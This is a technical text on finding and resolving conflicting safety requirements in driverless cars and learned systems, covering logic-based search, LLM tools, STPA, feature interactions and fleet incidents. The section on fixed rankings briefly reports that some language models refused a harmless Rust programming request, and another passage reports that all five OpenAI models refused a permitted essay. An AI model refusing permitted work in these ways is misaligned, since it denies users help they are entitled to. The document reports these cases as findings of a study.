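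1. Write the goals and the relevant domain assumptions in temporal logic. Here one goal is to brake hard for a person ahead, and the other is never to be hit from behind. The domain assumption is that a lorry following too closely will hit a car that brakes hard.

□(person ahead → ○ hard braking)

□ ¬ rear collision

□(lorry close ∧ ○ hard braking → ◇ rear collision)

2. Negate one goal. Negating the goal about rear collisions gives ◇ rear collision.
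3. Look for a statement that leads to this result and put its condition in place of the result. The domain assumption gives ◇(lorry close ∧ ○ hard braking).
4. Repeat for whatever remains that the car itself does. The car brakes hard whenever a person is ahead, so the candidate becomes ◇(lorry close ∧ person ahead).
5. Check that the candidate can occur and that the contradiction needs both goals. Lorries do tailgate cars that meet pedestrians, and dropping either goal removes the contradiction, so this is a boundary condition.

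The search uses only what someone has written down. If the engineers never recorded the assumption about the lorry, step 3 has no input and the search ends without finding a clash.

Regression also fails to find the clash between missed people and false alarms in the braking detector. Suppose the goals are to brake when a person is in the path and not to brake when the path is clear. Negating the first goal gives a case where a person is in the path and the car doesn't brake. Under the second goal, the car doesn't brake if the path is clear. The candidate clash is therefore a path that is both occupied and clear, which the engineer rightly discards as impossible. The real clash arises because the network cannot distinguish some occupied paths from clear ones. Logic can find it only if someone adds a statement of which scenes the network confuses, and for a learned component nobody knows that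 in advance.

### Automating the search

Programs can generate candidates much faster than people. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) uses local search, which improves a candidate formula through a series of small changes. A satisfiability solver, which determines whether any course of events can make a formula true, then checks each candidate. Ten goals require at least eleven checks, one to confirm that the candidate cannot hold together with all ten goals and ten to confirm that it can hold when each goal in turn is left out.

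Such a search can return many versions of the same clash, for example a person ahead and a close lorry, then the same situation in rain. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) argues that engineers should assess the most general versions, because narrower ones capture only part of the problem. *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (2021) proposes a test for redundancy, which removes the situations covered by one condition from a second condition and checks whether what remains is still a boundary condition. If it isn't, the engineer can resolve the first condition and drop the second. *ACoRe* describes a further stage before resolution, in which engineers rank the clashes by likelihood and severity.

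The method scales poorly. Satisfiability in this logic is PSPACE-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the length of the formulas. The number of combinations also grows with the number of requirements. Forty requirements form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and some clashes appear only in groups of three. Suppose a car must stay in its lane, must not stop in a tunnel and must not hit anything. If a fallen ladder blocks its lane in a tunnel, the car can meet any two of these requirements but not all three. Most safety requirements are also written as ordinary sentences, so someone must first translate them into logic.

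### Language models as readers of requirements

Several groups have tried language models on this task because the models can process ordinary sentences. *Automating the Detection of Requirement Dependencies Using Large Language Models* (Darif, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used specifications for adaptive headlights (40 requirements), a traffic jam assistant (25) and automated parking (50), all from a university course with industrial partners. Two researchers labelled the dependencies in 813 pairs of requirements and found only 15 conflicts. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

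In one conflict, the headlight system must alert the driver within five seconds of any malfunction but must not give more than three alerts in ten minutes. The boundary condition is a fourth malfunction within ten minutes.

The tool, LEREDD, gives GPT-5.4 a pair of requirements, definitions of the types of dependency and six labelled examples of each type. It recognises unrelated pairs well, with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.93, but is weaker on conflicts. For the headlight document, the reported scores correspond to six of ten conflicts found, with one false alarm. Without examples, the model found three. The comparison with other methods provides little evidence about conflicts, because that test set contained only two. LEREDD and BERT, an older language model that the researchers had trained for the task, each found one. The other baseline, which compares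 the words in the two requirements, doesn't look for conflicts.

A new project has no labelled conflicts, so its engineers would have to use examples from another system. When LEREDD used headlight examples to check the parking document, it found about one of four conflicts on average. When it also received extracts from the parking document, it found none. Darif and colleagues labelled only about a third of the 2,305 possible requirement pairs, those with the most similar wording, so nobody knows how many conflicts are among the rest. Requirements can conflict even when they share little wording, such as "Clear the lane after a collision" and "stay still when someone is under the car".

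Other tools generate the requirements as well as checking them. *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o mini different roles, such as safety, efficiency and energy use, and each copy wrote requirements from the same project description. The tool then picked out pairs of requirements with similar wording, asked the model whether they conflicted, and let the copies negotiate for up to three rounds. The researchers tested it on five project descriptions of 58 to 323 words and compared it with two earlier tools, MARE and iReDev, which they rebuilt from published descriptions because no code was available.

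QUARE resolved 25.0 per cent of the conflicts it detected, against 66.7 per cent for MARE and 46.7 per cent for iReDev. Cheng and colleagues attribute the low rate to better detection, since QUARE detected 3.2 times as many conflicts as MARE. If the average rates apply to the total counts, then for every 100 conflicts MARE detects, it resolves 67 and leaves 33, while QUARE detects 320 in the same material, resolves 80 and leaves 240. A tool can therefore have a high resolution rate because it has overlooked the harder conflicts. But the study had no independent list of real conflicts, so some of the extra 220 may be false alarms. QUARE passes unresolved conflicts to a step that merges requirements by priority, and by default it gives safety the same weight as energy use.

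The study's main example shows how a resolution can leave a gap. The safety role allowed 500 milliseconds for combining and verifying sensor data, while the efficiency role demanded 30. They settled on a quick check within 30 milliseconds in at least 99 per cent of cases and a thorough check within 500 milliseconds for anomalies. The car keeps planning with the quick result while the thorough check runs. At 50 km/h it travels about 7 metres in 500 milliseconds, so a further requirement is needed on what the car may do before the thorough check finishes. If the car plans ten times a second, the quick check could also miss its 30-millisecond limit in up to 360 planning cycles an hour.

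The same group then tried to make such decisions traceable. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats every proposal, criticism and revision as an argument that may attack others. Under its stricter setting, the tool accepts arguments that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the sensor example, two arguments attack the original 500-millisecond proposal. The final compromise defeats one of them, the revision just before it, and the other is also defeated. The tool therefore accepts both the original proposal and the compromise that replaced it. An accepted proposal is evidently not always compatible with the other requirements, so a later merging step has to resolve the conflict.

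Three raters gave ArgRE's justifications 4.32 out of 5, against 3.07 for a version without the argument graph, across 21 requirements. For the simpler version, the raters saw only a list of final requirements, so its lower score is unsurprising. However, the requirements accepted with the graph covered 84.7 per cent of the applicable clauses in standards, down from 98.2. Cheng and colleagues state that they did not test whether the negotiated conflicts resemble those of real stakeholders.

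None of these studies shows that a language model can find the clashes in a full safety specification. The documents were short, the known conflicts were few, and QUARE and ArgRE both ran on a small model from 2024. Newer models may read better, but they would still miss the clash between the braking detector's two limits, which appears only in test results.

### Setting principles against each other

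Testing the learned component directly avoids this problem, and researchers have done so on a large scale with language models. Developers train these models partly on a model specification, a document that states how the model should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for situations in which the principles in such documents clash. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations. They then used language models to write requests whose answers must favour one value in a pair over the other. One request is for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs.

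This produced over 410,000 scenarios, and the researchers kept a varied set of about 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it) and used it to score every answer. The researchers measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and taking the larger figure. They set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which the models would reach if half of them scored 2 and half scored 5. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

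Models from different companies may disagree because the companies want different behaviour, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that a specification has a gap. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested five OpenAI models that share one published specification, and three language models judged whether the answers complied with it. All five models failed in 1.1 per cent of random scenarios and in 5.1 per cent of scenarios where they disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7 per cent at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7 per cent at the highest. If five very different answers all violate the specification, there may be no answer that complies with it.

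The researchers read individual cases and found several kinds of gap. The instruction to assume good intentions clashed with safety restrictions when a request could serve either research or harm. In other cases, all the answers complied with the specification but differed widely in quality. When asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected, and the specification gave no reason to prefer those answers.

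The judges were also language models, and they agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42. Zhang and colleagues treat this as further evidence of unclear wording. That is plausible, but the limited agreement also makes the failure rates less certain. Searching for disagreement between models can also miss gaps. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, so the search would not have flagged the case, although the judges found that refusing broke the specification's rule on presenting any point of view.

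A car developer could use the same approach by training several pedestrian detectors and collecting the scenes on which they disagree. Those scenes would be good candidates for the unclear cases that regression can't find. However, detectors trained on the same images would make some of the same mistakes, and the method would miss those scenes because the detectors agree.

### Five ways to resolve a clash

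Engineers can resolve a known clash by ranking the requirements, weakening one or more of them, preventing the boundary condition, restricting the operating conditions or writing a new rule. In the invented test results for the braking detector, no threshold met both limits, and every way of resolving that clash creates a new requirement.

| Resolution | Applied to the braking detector | New requirement |
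|---|---|---|
| Rank the requirements | Meet the limit on misses first, then keep false brakings as low as possible | Limit the harm that false brakings cause to traffic behind |
| Weaken them | Raise both limits from 1 to 2 | Another part of the car must protect the additional pedestrians missed |
| Prevent the boundary condition | Add a thermal camera so that fewer scenes are unclear | The thermal camera must detect people whom the ordinary camera misses |
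| Restrict the operating conditions | Drive only in dry daylight | The car must foresee rain or darkness and reach a safe place in time |
| Write a new rule | Slow gently for an unclear shape and brake hard for a clear one | The detector must make up its output within a second |

A ranking needs numerical limits to be usable. If avoiding misses came strictly before everything else, the developer would set the threshold at zero and the car would brake constantly. Setting it at 0.3 meets the limit on misses but causes eight false brakings per 10,000 km. Braking less hard when a vehicle is close behind would limit the harm from these, but it brings back the clash between stopping for the person ahead and not being hit by the lorry behind.

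Weakening both limits to 2 makes the detector acceptable at a threshold of 0.5, but it changes only the document. If the original limit on misses came from a hazard analysis, the developer has to show that something else, such as a lower speed, makes up for the extra missed pedestrian in every 1,000 encounters.

The thermal camera's required performance can be calculated. Suppose the ordinary detector uses a threshold of 0.7, at which it misses 6 people per 1,000 and brakes falsely 0.5 times per 10,000 km. The car now brakes if either camera reports a person. To reduce misses to 1 per 1,000, the thermal camera must catch at least five of every six people the ordinary camera misses, while adding no more than 0.5 false brakings per 10,000 km. Good results on pedestrians in general would not be enough, because both cameras may fail together on a hot evening, when the road is as warm as a person.

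A car restricted to certain operating conditions must recognise when it is about to leave them. For example, if it may drive only in daylight and the nearest safe stopping place is ten minutes away, it must predict darkness at least ten minutes ahead, because detecting darkness once it has fallen would be too late.

A new rule could have the car slow at 2 m/s² when the probability of a person is between 0.3 and 0.7, and brake at 7 m/s² when it is above 0.7. At 50 km/h, with the usual half second before braking starts, a car that slows gently for one second and then brakes fully stops in about 30 metres. It would need about 35 metres if it did nothing during that second, and about 21 if it braked fully at once. The rule therefore works only for people first detected at least 30 metres away, and only if one more second of images makes the scene clear.

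### When a fixed ranking meets a new case

The usual objection to ranking is that engineers choose the order with particular situations in mind, and it can be wrong in others they did not foresee. Ranking "stop when unsure" above "keep moving" may be sensible on a city street, but on a level crossing it could make a car stop on the tracks when unsure about a plastic bag. Putting safety first can also cause needless failures. Zhang and colleagues found that some larger language models refused a routine programming request because it involved Rust's "unsafe" feature, while smaller models correctly treated the request as harmless.

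Defenders of ranking can reply that a system without a written order still follows some order, which training has set and nobody has reviewed. The stress test supports this. Where the specifications were ambiguous, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. A written ranking at least lets a reviewer find the problem at the level crossing before a car encounters it.

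A ranking can also include a fallback for cases it doesn't cover. For example, when two requirements attack each other, ArgRE's stricter setting leaves both out and flags the gap for a person to decide. This works while engineers are still writing the specification, but the decision can't stay open while a car is moving.

*Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) proposes a fallback for use while a system is running. Engineers decide in advance when the system should weaken a goal and when it should abandon the goal and call a human. The paper deals with obstacles to a single goal, but the same choices arise when requirements clash. In its care-home example, the trigger for the fallback is an index that rises as a resident ignores, refuses or responds slowly to prompts. The index reaches 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and 0.56 after five, still below the 0.6 threshold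 for switching to more protective behaviour. Because the index uses the record of interactions, it can rise even if a sensor has frozen.

In simulation, this reduced silent failures from 96 per cent with a sensor-only system to nearly zero, though the result depends on the simulated behaviour of residents and sensors. In a separate test on recorded runs of seven language models, the mechanism meaningfully improved refusals of harmful tasks only for the two models that already refused more than 80 per cent of them.

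A fallback to a human suits a care home, where a carer may have minutes to respond. It is much less useful for a car that has one second to decide whether to brake. The car's fallback has to be an automatic action, such as slowing down, and the engineers must check that this action is safe in places like the level crossing.

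## Safety properties that exist only in the whole system

A fallback such as slowing down when the detector is unsure has to work with the rest of the car. If cruise control speeds the car up at the same moment, the fallback achieves nothing, even though both functions meet their own requirements. Engineers can resolve every clash they know of and still leave out requirements like this, because these concern what the parts do together.

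### Emergent properties and emergent requirements

An emergent property belongs to a whole system and depends on how the components interact. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is an emergent property. In her example, an engineer can judge how reliably a valve in an industrial plant opens on command by examining the valve alone. But whether opening it is safe depends on what is in the pipe and what the rest of the plant is doing, so even a perfectly reliable valve can contribute to an accident.

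Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report that a seminar of safety and machine learning specialists concluded that safety is a property of the whole system, not of a learned component. They call a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction in terms. A developer can measure a component's performance but has to work out from the system's requirements how much performance is enough. The seminar found no settled method for doing that.

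An emergent requirement is one that people did not recognise from the start, whereas an emergent property arises from several parts of a system working together. A car's stopping distance is an emergent property because it depends on the detector's delay, the speed, the brakes and the tyres. The requirement to stop in time is not emergent, since engineers know about it from the start. An emergent requirement may also concern a single component. Once Cruise's engineers wanted a car to stay still with someone trapped beneath it, some component had to detect a person in that position.

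Gaps form most easily where the two overlap, when safety depends on an interaction that nobody has yet written a requirement for. In the notation of Zave and Jackson, suppose the components have specifications S₁ to Sₙ. The safety argument then needs

D, S₁, …, Sₙ ⊢ R

In a composition failure, the system violates R even though D is true and every component meets its own specification. Testing the components one by one therefore finds no fault.

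A car can raise too many false alarms even when each of its components meets its own limit. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) shows a typical architecture for a driverless car with eight vision components. It recommends that every learned component have its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. Suppose each of eight detectors raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of scenes, the most it is allowed, and the car slows whenever any of them does. If their errors are independent, the car slows needlessly in 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 per cent, of scenes, which breaks a system requirement of at most 2 per cent. The engineers can fix this by lowering each detector's limit to 0.25 per cent.

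### A detector that misses one frame in twenty

Dividing up an error budget is not enough when the harm depends on how the errors fall in time. Suppose a detector misses a person in 5 per cent of frames, and the car brakes in time if the detector finds the person in at least one of five successive frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million encounters. Now suppose a different detector always finds 95 per cent of people and never finds the other 5 per cent, perhaps because they wear dark clothes at night. Its misses within an encounter always coincide, so the car fails in 5 per cent of encounters, 160,000 times as often. Both detectors miss one frame in twenty, and both meet a requirement for 95 per cent average detection.

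Real detectors lie somewhere in between. Let r be the chance that the detector misses the person again after missing her in the previous frame. If whether it misses her in a frame depends only on whether it missed her in the previous one, the chance of missing all five is 0.05 × r⁴. Every detector in the following table misses 5 per cent of frames.

| Chance r that another miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Encounters in which the car fails |
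|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1.05 frames | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 50% | 2 frames | 1 in 320 |
| 80% | 5 frames | 1 in 49 |
| 100% | The whole encounter | 1 in 20 |

The missing requirement is therefore a limit on r, or on the length of a run of misses. If the car may fail in at most 1 encounter in 100,000, r must be no higher than about 12 per cent, so after a miss the detector must find the person in the next frame at least about 88 per cent of the time. If r stayed at 50 per cent, the developer would have to cut the overall share of missed frames from 5 per cent to 0.016 per cent to reach the same target.

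Ordinary training does not push a network towards short runs of misses. As the National Academies note, learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average error over the whole training set, and all four detectors in the table are equally good on that measure. An update can lower the average error and still make the car more dangerous. Suppose a retrained network misses 4 per cent of frames with an r of 80 per cent, where the old one missed 5 per cent with an r of 50 per cent. The car now fails in 1 encounter in 61, up from 1 in 320.

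Whether correlated errors help or do harm depends on how the system combines its parts, so it can't be determined by studying the detector alone. Coinciding errors would help with the eight novelty detectors, because eight false alarms in the same scene slow the car only once. They do harm across the five frames, because the system relies on a later frame to make up for an error in an earlier one.

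How strongly a detector's errors correlate also depends on what causes them. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception components, gives two causes of errors in locating an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent from one frame to the next, but those caused by the car's reflective surface cannot, because the surface stays the same throughout the encounter. A safety case therefore needs a separate argument for each condition, since one overall value of r would hide the difference.

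### From runs of misses to requirements

The number of consecutive frames in which a detector can miss an object before the situation becomes dangerous depends on other parts of the system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case in which a car approaches a stopped car. A tracker remembers detected objects but loses an object after nine consecutive misses. According to a physics calculation, five more misses then lead to a crash. The dangerous run is therefore 14 misses, nine because of the tracker's design and five because of the car's movement. Neither number appears in the detector's specification unless someone adds it from elsewhere. If a detector missed 5 per cent of frames independently, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be below one in a billion billion, but if the misses always coincided, it would be 1 in 20.

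Some developers do write such requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. One requirement limits missed pedestrians within 50 metres to 7 per cent. Another covers sequences of five images taken over half a second. In 99 per cent of these sequences, the system may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

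The requirement on sequences is stricter than the one on the average. A detector with a miss rate of 7 per cent and independent misses would fail it, because only about 96 per cent of sequences would have one miss or none. To pass, the detector would need a miss rate of about 3.3 per cent if misses were independent, or 1 per cent if they always coincided. The requirement still allows the detector to miss someone in all five frames of one sequence in a hundred, which would be far too many for the car in the earlier example.

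SMIRK's developers also linked their requirements to requirements on the data, but marked the one on sequences as unrelated to the data. Their data requirements cover clothing, distance, viewing angle and partial concealment, and a collection of single images can satisfy them all. Shuffled single images cannot show whether misses occur in consecutive frames. The test data need unbroken sequences of the same person, with enough sequences in each condition to estimate how long runs of misses last.

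SMIRK shows another way that components can each work correctly and still be unsafe together. Before the car brakes, a radar must report an object on a collision course, a network must recognise a pedestrian, an anomaly detector must accept the image as similar to the training data, and the result must pass a set of rules for physical plausibility. The anomaly detector is meant to prevent braking for false detections. If a person in an unusual costume walks into the road, the network could correctly recognise a pedestrian and the anomaly detector could correctly report that the image is unlike the training data, so the car would not brake.

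### When an error matters

Simulations confirm that average detection predicts collisions poorly. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) removed the perception software from Apollo, an open-source driving system, and fed the planner simulated detections with errors they had designed. In one set of tests, the car came up behind another vehicle and followed it to a red light. The researchers varied how often the vehicle ahead went undetected and for how long, and ran each experiment at least 30 times.

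Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75 per cent, but a higher share did not reduce them further. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. Even with infrequent detection, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short.

In a second scenario, a pedestrian crossed the car's path, and the simulated perception system detected him in every frame but sometimes treated him as a new object. As the chance of losing his track approached 50 per cent, the planner could no longer estimate his speed and did not brake, much as in the Uber crash. The detector would still have scored perfectly. A vehicle straight ahead is an obstacle whatever path the planner predicts for it, but the planner can identify a person approaching from the side as an obstacle only if it can predict his path. A requirement on gaps in detection would therefore cover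 the first scenario but not the second, which needs a requirement on keeping the same identity for the same person.

In a third scenario, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, and the car failed to handle the situation safely even when the simulated perception had little or no error. The weakness was in the planner, so better perception could not have helped. Piazzoni and colleagues conclude that engineers have to judge perception and planning together. They used artificial perception errors and tested one version of one planner, so the 75 per cent figure does not apply to other cars. Their finding that gap length matters more than detection frequency is more likely to hold elsewhere, since any planner that remembers objects for a while can compensate for short gaps but not long ones.

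The reverse case, in which a part fails but the system still works, also complicates testing. According to *MoDitector* (2025), the modules of a driving system can often tolerate some of each other's errors, so a test of one module may report faults that never lead to a crash. *MoDitector* searches for failures of the whole system that mainly originate in one chosen module, such as perception, prediction, planning or control. The developer then knows both that the failure affects the whole system and where to start the repair, which a test of only the module or only the whole car would not show.

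### Driving features that override each other

Parts can also interfere with each other through a shared actuator, such as the brakes. Engineers call this feature interaction, where a feature is a function such as cruise control. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) looked for dangerous interactions in SafeDrive, a partly self-driving system from the company IEE.

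SafeDrive has four features. Cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, sign recognition stops the car at stop signs and keeps it within speed limits, pedestrian protection brakes for people, and emergency braking brakes for other obstacles. All four can command the brakes and the throttle, and an integration component chooses which command to carry out. Emergency braking also accelerates the car back to its earlier speed once it detects no obstacles ahead, so it could command acceleration just as pedestrian protection starts to brake.

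IEE's engineers already knew of several such interactions and had written two alternative sets of priority rules to resolve them. The researchers tested both versions as executable models in a driving simulator. Each test fixed the starting positions and speeds of the car, a vehicle ahead and a pedestrian, the position of one traffic sign, and the fog level (one of ten).

Their program, FITEST, works like selective breeding. It runs a varied initial set of tests, keeps those that come closest to a target, and combines and alters them to produce the next set. Each test's score has three stages.

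1. The test must make the integration component use a particular branch of its priority rules.
2. While that happens, the integration component must replace a feature's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking.
3. The car must then violate the safety requirement that the overridden feature is responsible for.

The researchers compared a search using the full score with one that omitted the second stage, which is new, and with one that aimed only to cover every branch. They ran each search 20 times on each version of SafeDrive, for up to 12 hours a run.

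| Search | Mean failures found, version 1 | Mean failures found, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branches and violations | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

A result counted as an interaction failure only if the complete system violated a requirement and the responsible feature, run alone in the same situation, did not. This test applies the definition of a composition failure directly. Every search used every branch of the priority rules in every run, so a developer who required full branch coverage would have met that requirement with most of the failures still undiscovered.

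The comparison with the branch-only search somewhat favours FITEST, because that search has no target left once it has covered every branch. FITEST still found more than twice as many failures as the other search, which is a fairer comparison. Several failures may share one cause, so the figures do not give the number of separate design errors. The researchers showed four randomly chosen failures to experts at IEE, who confirmed that all four came from interactions. The experts had not known of these failures and saw ways to avoid them by changing the priority rules.

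FITEST could find only violations of five listed requirements, none of which concerned being hit from behind. The simulation had no vehicle following the car, and harder braking always counted as safer in the score. The search would therefore not have found the clash between braking for a person and avoiding being hit by a tailgating lorry.

In *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems* (2020), Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues went on to look for ways to repair such failures automatically, a problem that had received little study.

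The 2018 study does not present SafeDrive's features as learned, so composition failures can occur without machine learning. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, distinguish between risk caused by interactions among many components and risk caused by the opacity of a trained model. The distinction helps an engineer choose a remedy, because making a network easier to explain does not settle which feature should control the brakes. In a system with learned parts, though, the two risks combine, because a network's commands depend on errors that nobody specified and that may change with each retraining.

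### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Searching a simulator requires an executable model, but engineers would like to find interactions before they have one. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) lets them do this on paper. It is based on Leveson's view that accidents happen because controllers fail to keep a process within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. Leveson and John Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out four steps, shown here for a car like SafeDrive.

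In the first step, the analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses. For the car, one hazard is that it gets too close to a person to stop in time. The analysts reverse this hazard to get a constraint on the whole system, which is that the car must always keep enough distance to stop.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of every controller, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. Here the controllers include the four features, the integration component and the driver. The diagram shows that several controllers send commands to the same brakes, which a list of components would not show.

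In the third step, the analysts consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The results for the braking command might be as follows.

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The car keeps its speed with a person in its path |
| The controller gives the command when it should not | The car brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
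| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts when the person is already closer than the stopping distance |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes with the person still in its path |

The fourth step is to work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. In one scenario for the last row of the table, the car's nose dips as it brakes, which shifts the camera's view and makes the detector miss the person for several frames. The controller's picture of the road, which Leveson calls its process model, now shows a clear path, so the controller releases the brakes. In another scenario, the detector works perfectly, but the vehicle ahead drives off and the integration component accepts cruise control's command to follow it. Each scenario leads to a requirement. For the first, the car might have to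 keep braking until it has seen a clear path for a set number of frames. Neither scenario requires a component to break, so a method that starts from broken parts would tend to overlook both.

### Applying the analysis to learned components

A learned component has no written rules to inspect, so in the fourth step analysts tend to get no further than "the detector is wrong". *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds the model's development, from data collection onwards, to the control structure. It also divides the network into layers so that analysts can look for causes inside it.

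The first extension treats the developers as controllers, the release of a new network as a command, and test results as feedback. In the earlier example, a team released a network that missed fewer frames but missed them in longer runs. In STPA, this release would be recorded as an unsafe control action. The causal scenario would be that the team's feedback contained only an average. The resulting requirement, to report the length of runs before every release, applies to the organisation rather than the network. The second extension is harder to use, because engineers rarely know what an individual layer contributes to a decision such as whether to brake.

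The evidence on how much STPA finds is mixed. The *STPA Handbook*, written by the method's developers, reports that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods found and many more, often involving software or unsafe behaviour in which no part had failed. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, which works through how each part can fail, on a forward collision avoidance system. The two methods gave similar results. This was a single case study, and it could not show how many hazards both methods had missed, because nobody has a complete list of hazards to check the results against.

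STPA produces scenarios, not probabilities. It could reveal that a run of misses is dangerous, but an engineer would still need the calculation with r to set the limit. It also depends on how well the analysts choose conditions. SafeDrive's engineers knew that their features competed for the brakes, which a control structure would show, and they had written rules for the interactions they foresaw. The search still found combinations of speed, distance and timing in which those rules failed. It therefore works best to apply STPA first, then use the unsafe control actions it identifies as targets for the search in simulation.

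The analysts also have to decide what the system includes. If they draw only one car, one operator and one road, the diagram cannot show interactions between cars.

### Many cars at once

Two driverless cars may both obey a requirement to give way and end up waiting for each other at a junction. A test with only one driverless car would never produce this standstill. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes EVITA, a tool that simulates several such vehicles together to find collisions that tests of single vehicles miss. Two earlier tools, TIAV and DoppelTest, also look for such collisions, but few others test interacting vehicles. EVITA adds a measure of the different ways vehicles interact, so that the search explores many kinds of encounter instead of repeatedly finding the same one.

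A power cut in San Francisco showed that cars can also interact without coming near each other. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights, but many stopped and blocked streets. Some stood at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle, so drivers had to steer around them.

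Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains what happened. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts. On that Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent a burst of requests. This created a backlog, so some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

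An invented example shows why the same rule can work in a small power cut and fail in a large one. Suppose the staff can answer five requests a minute. A small power cut produces two requests a minute, so each car waits only seconds. A large one produces eight, so the backlog grows by three every minute. After half an hour, 90 cars are waiting and blocking the street, and the next car to ask will wait 18 minutes. The delay grows because there are four times as many requests, even though the cars and staff perform as well as they did in the small power cut.

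On an ordinary day, cars request help at unrelated times, so a small team can serve many of them because few ask at once. A power cut gives them all the same reason to ask at the same time. This might hardly change the average number of requests per car over a year, so we can't tell from that average whether requests come together, just as we can't tell from the average number of missed frames whether the misses do.

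A requirement for one car, such as "ask when unsure at a dark signal", is therefore incomplete for a fleet. The fleet also needs either a limit on the number of open requests or enough staff for a citywide event, and it needs a rule for what a car does if no answer arrives in time. That rule is the most important, since any team can be overwhelmed. It is also the hardest to write, because a car that is unsure whether to cross should not simply cross, but a car that stays put may block an ambulance.

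Waymo responded by pausing the service, having its cars pull over and then returning them to their depots in waves. It then began giving all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added as a precaution. Whether the change is safe depends on how often those checks had stopped a car from making a mistake, which Waymo's account does not include.

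Waymo's account also omits how many requests the cars made, how long they waited, and how many staff were answering. The company blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the number of dark signals. That may well be right, since the police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, but nobody outside the company can tell from this account how much the cars contributed. Waymo's admission that the backlog of requests added to the congestion is more convincing, because the company had no reason to exaggerate it.

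A commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. Remote staff who handle each car separately may not see that they should help the car at the front of the jam before the one that asked first. The order in which staff respond is then also a safety matter, and it is a property of the fleet rather than of any single car.

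### Requirements for a swarm

The problem is explicit in robot swarms, whose designers rely on emergent behaviour. Each robot follows fairly simple rules and communicates only with its neighbours, and the swarm's useful behaviour arises from these interactions. Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023), in *AERoS*, point out that existing safety standards for service and industrial robots cover individual robots but not swarm behaviour. They propose a process to fill this gap, adapted from AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring learned components.

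The example is a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests, where robots collect, store and return jackets in small containers. The assurance process has six stages, and each adds evidence to a safety case.

| Stage | Work | Example from the cloakroom |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Identify hazards of the whole swarm | Robots block an important route |
| Safety requirements | Set measurable limits for the swarm | Limit how often robots come close to people |
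| Data | Specify what robots can sense and share, and how to test them | Robots exchange data only within 5 metres |
| Modelling | Choose rules for single robots that produce the wanted swarm behaviour | Cap each robot's speed to limit collisions |
| Verification | Check the swarm against the safety requirements | Estimate how long robots stay stationary |
| Deployment | Test the swarm in realistic settings and record differences from the earlier tests | Run it first in a controlled storage area |

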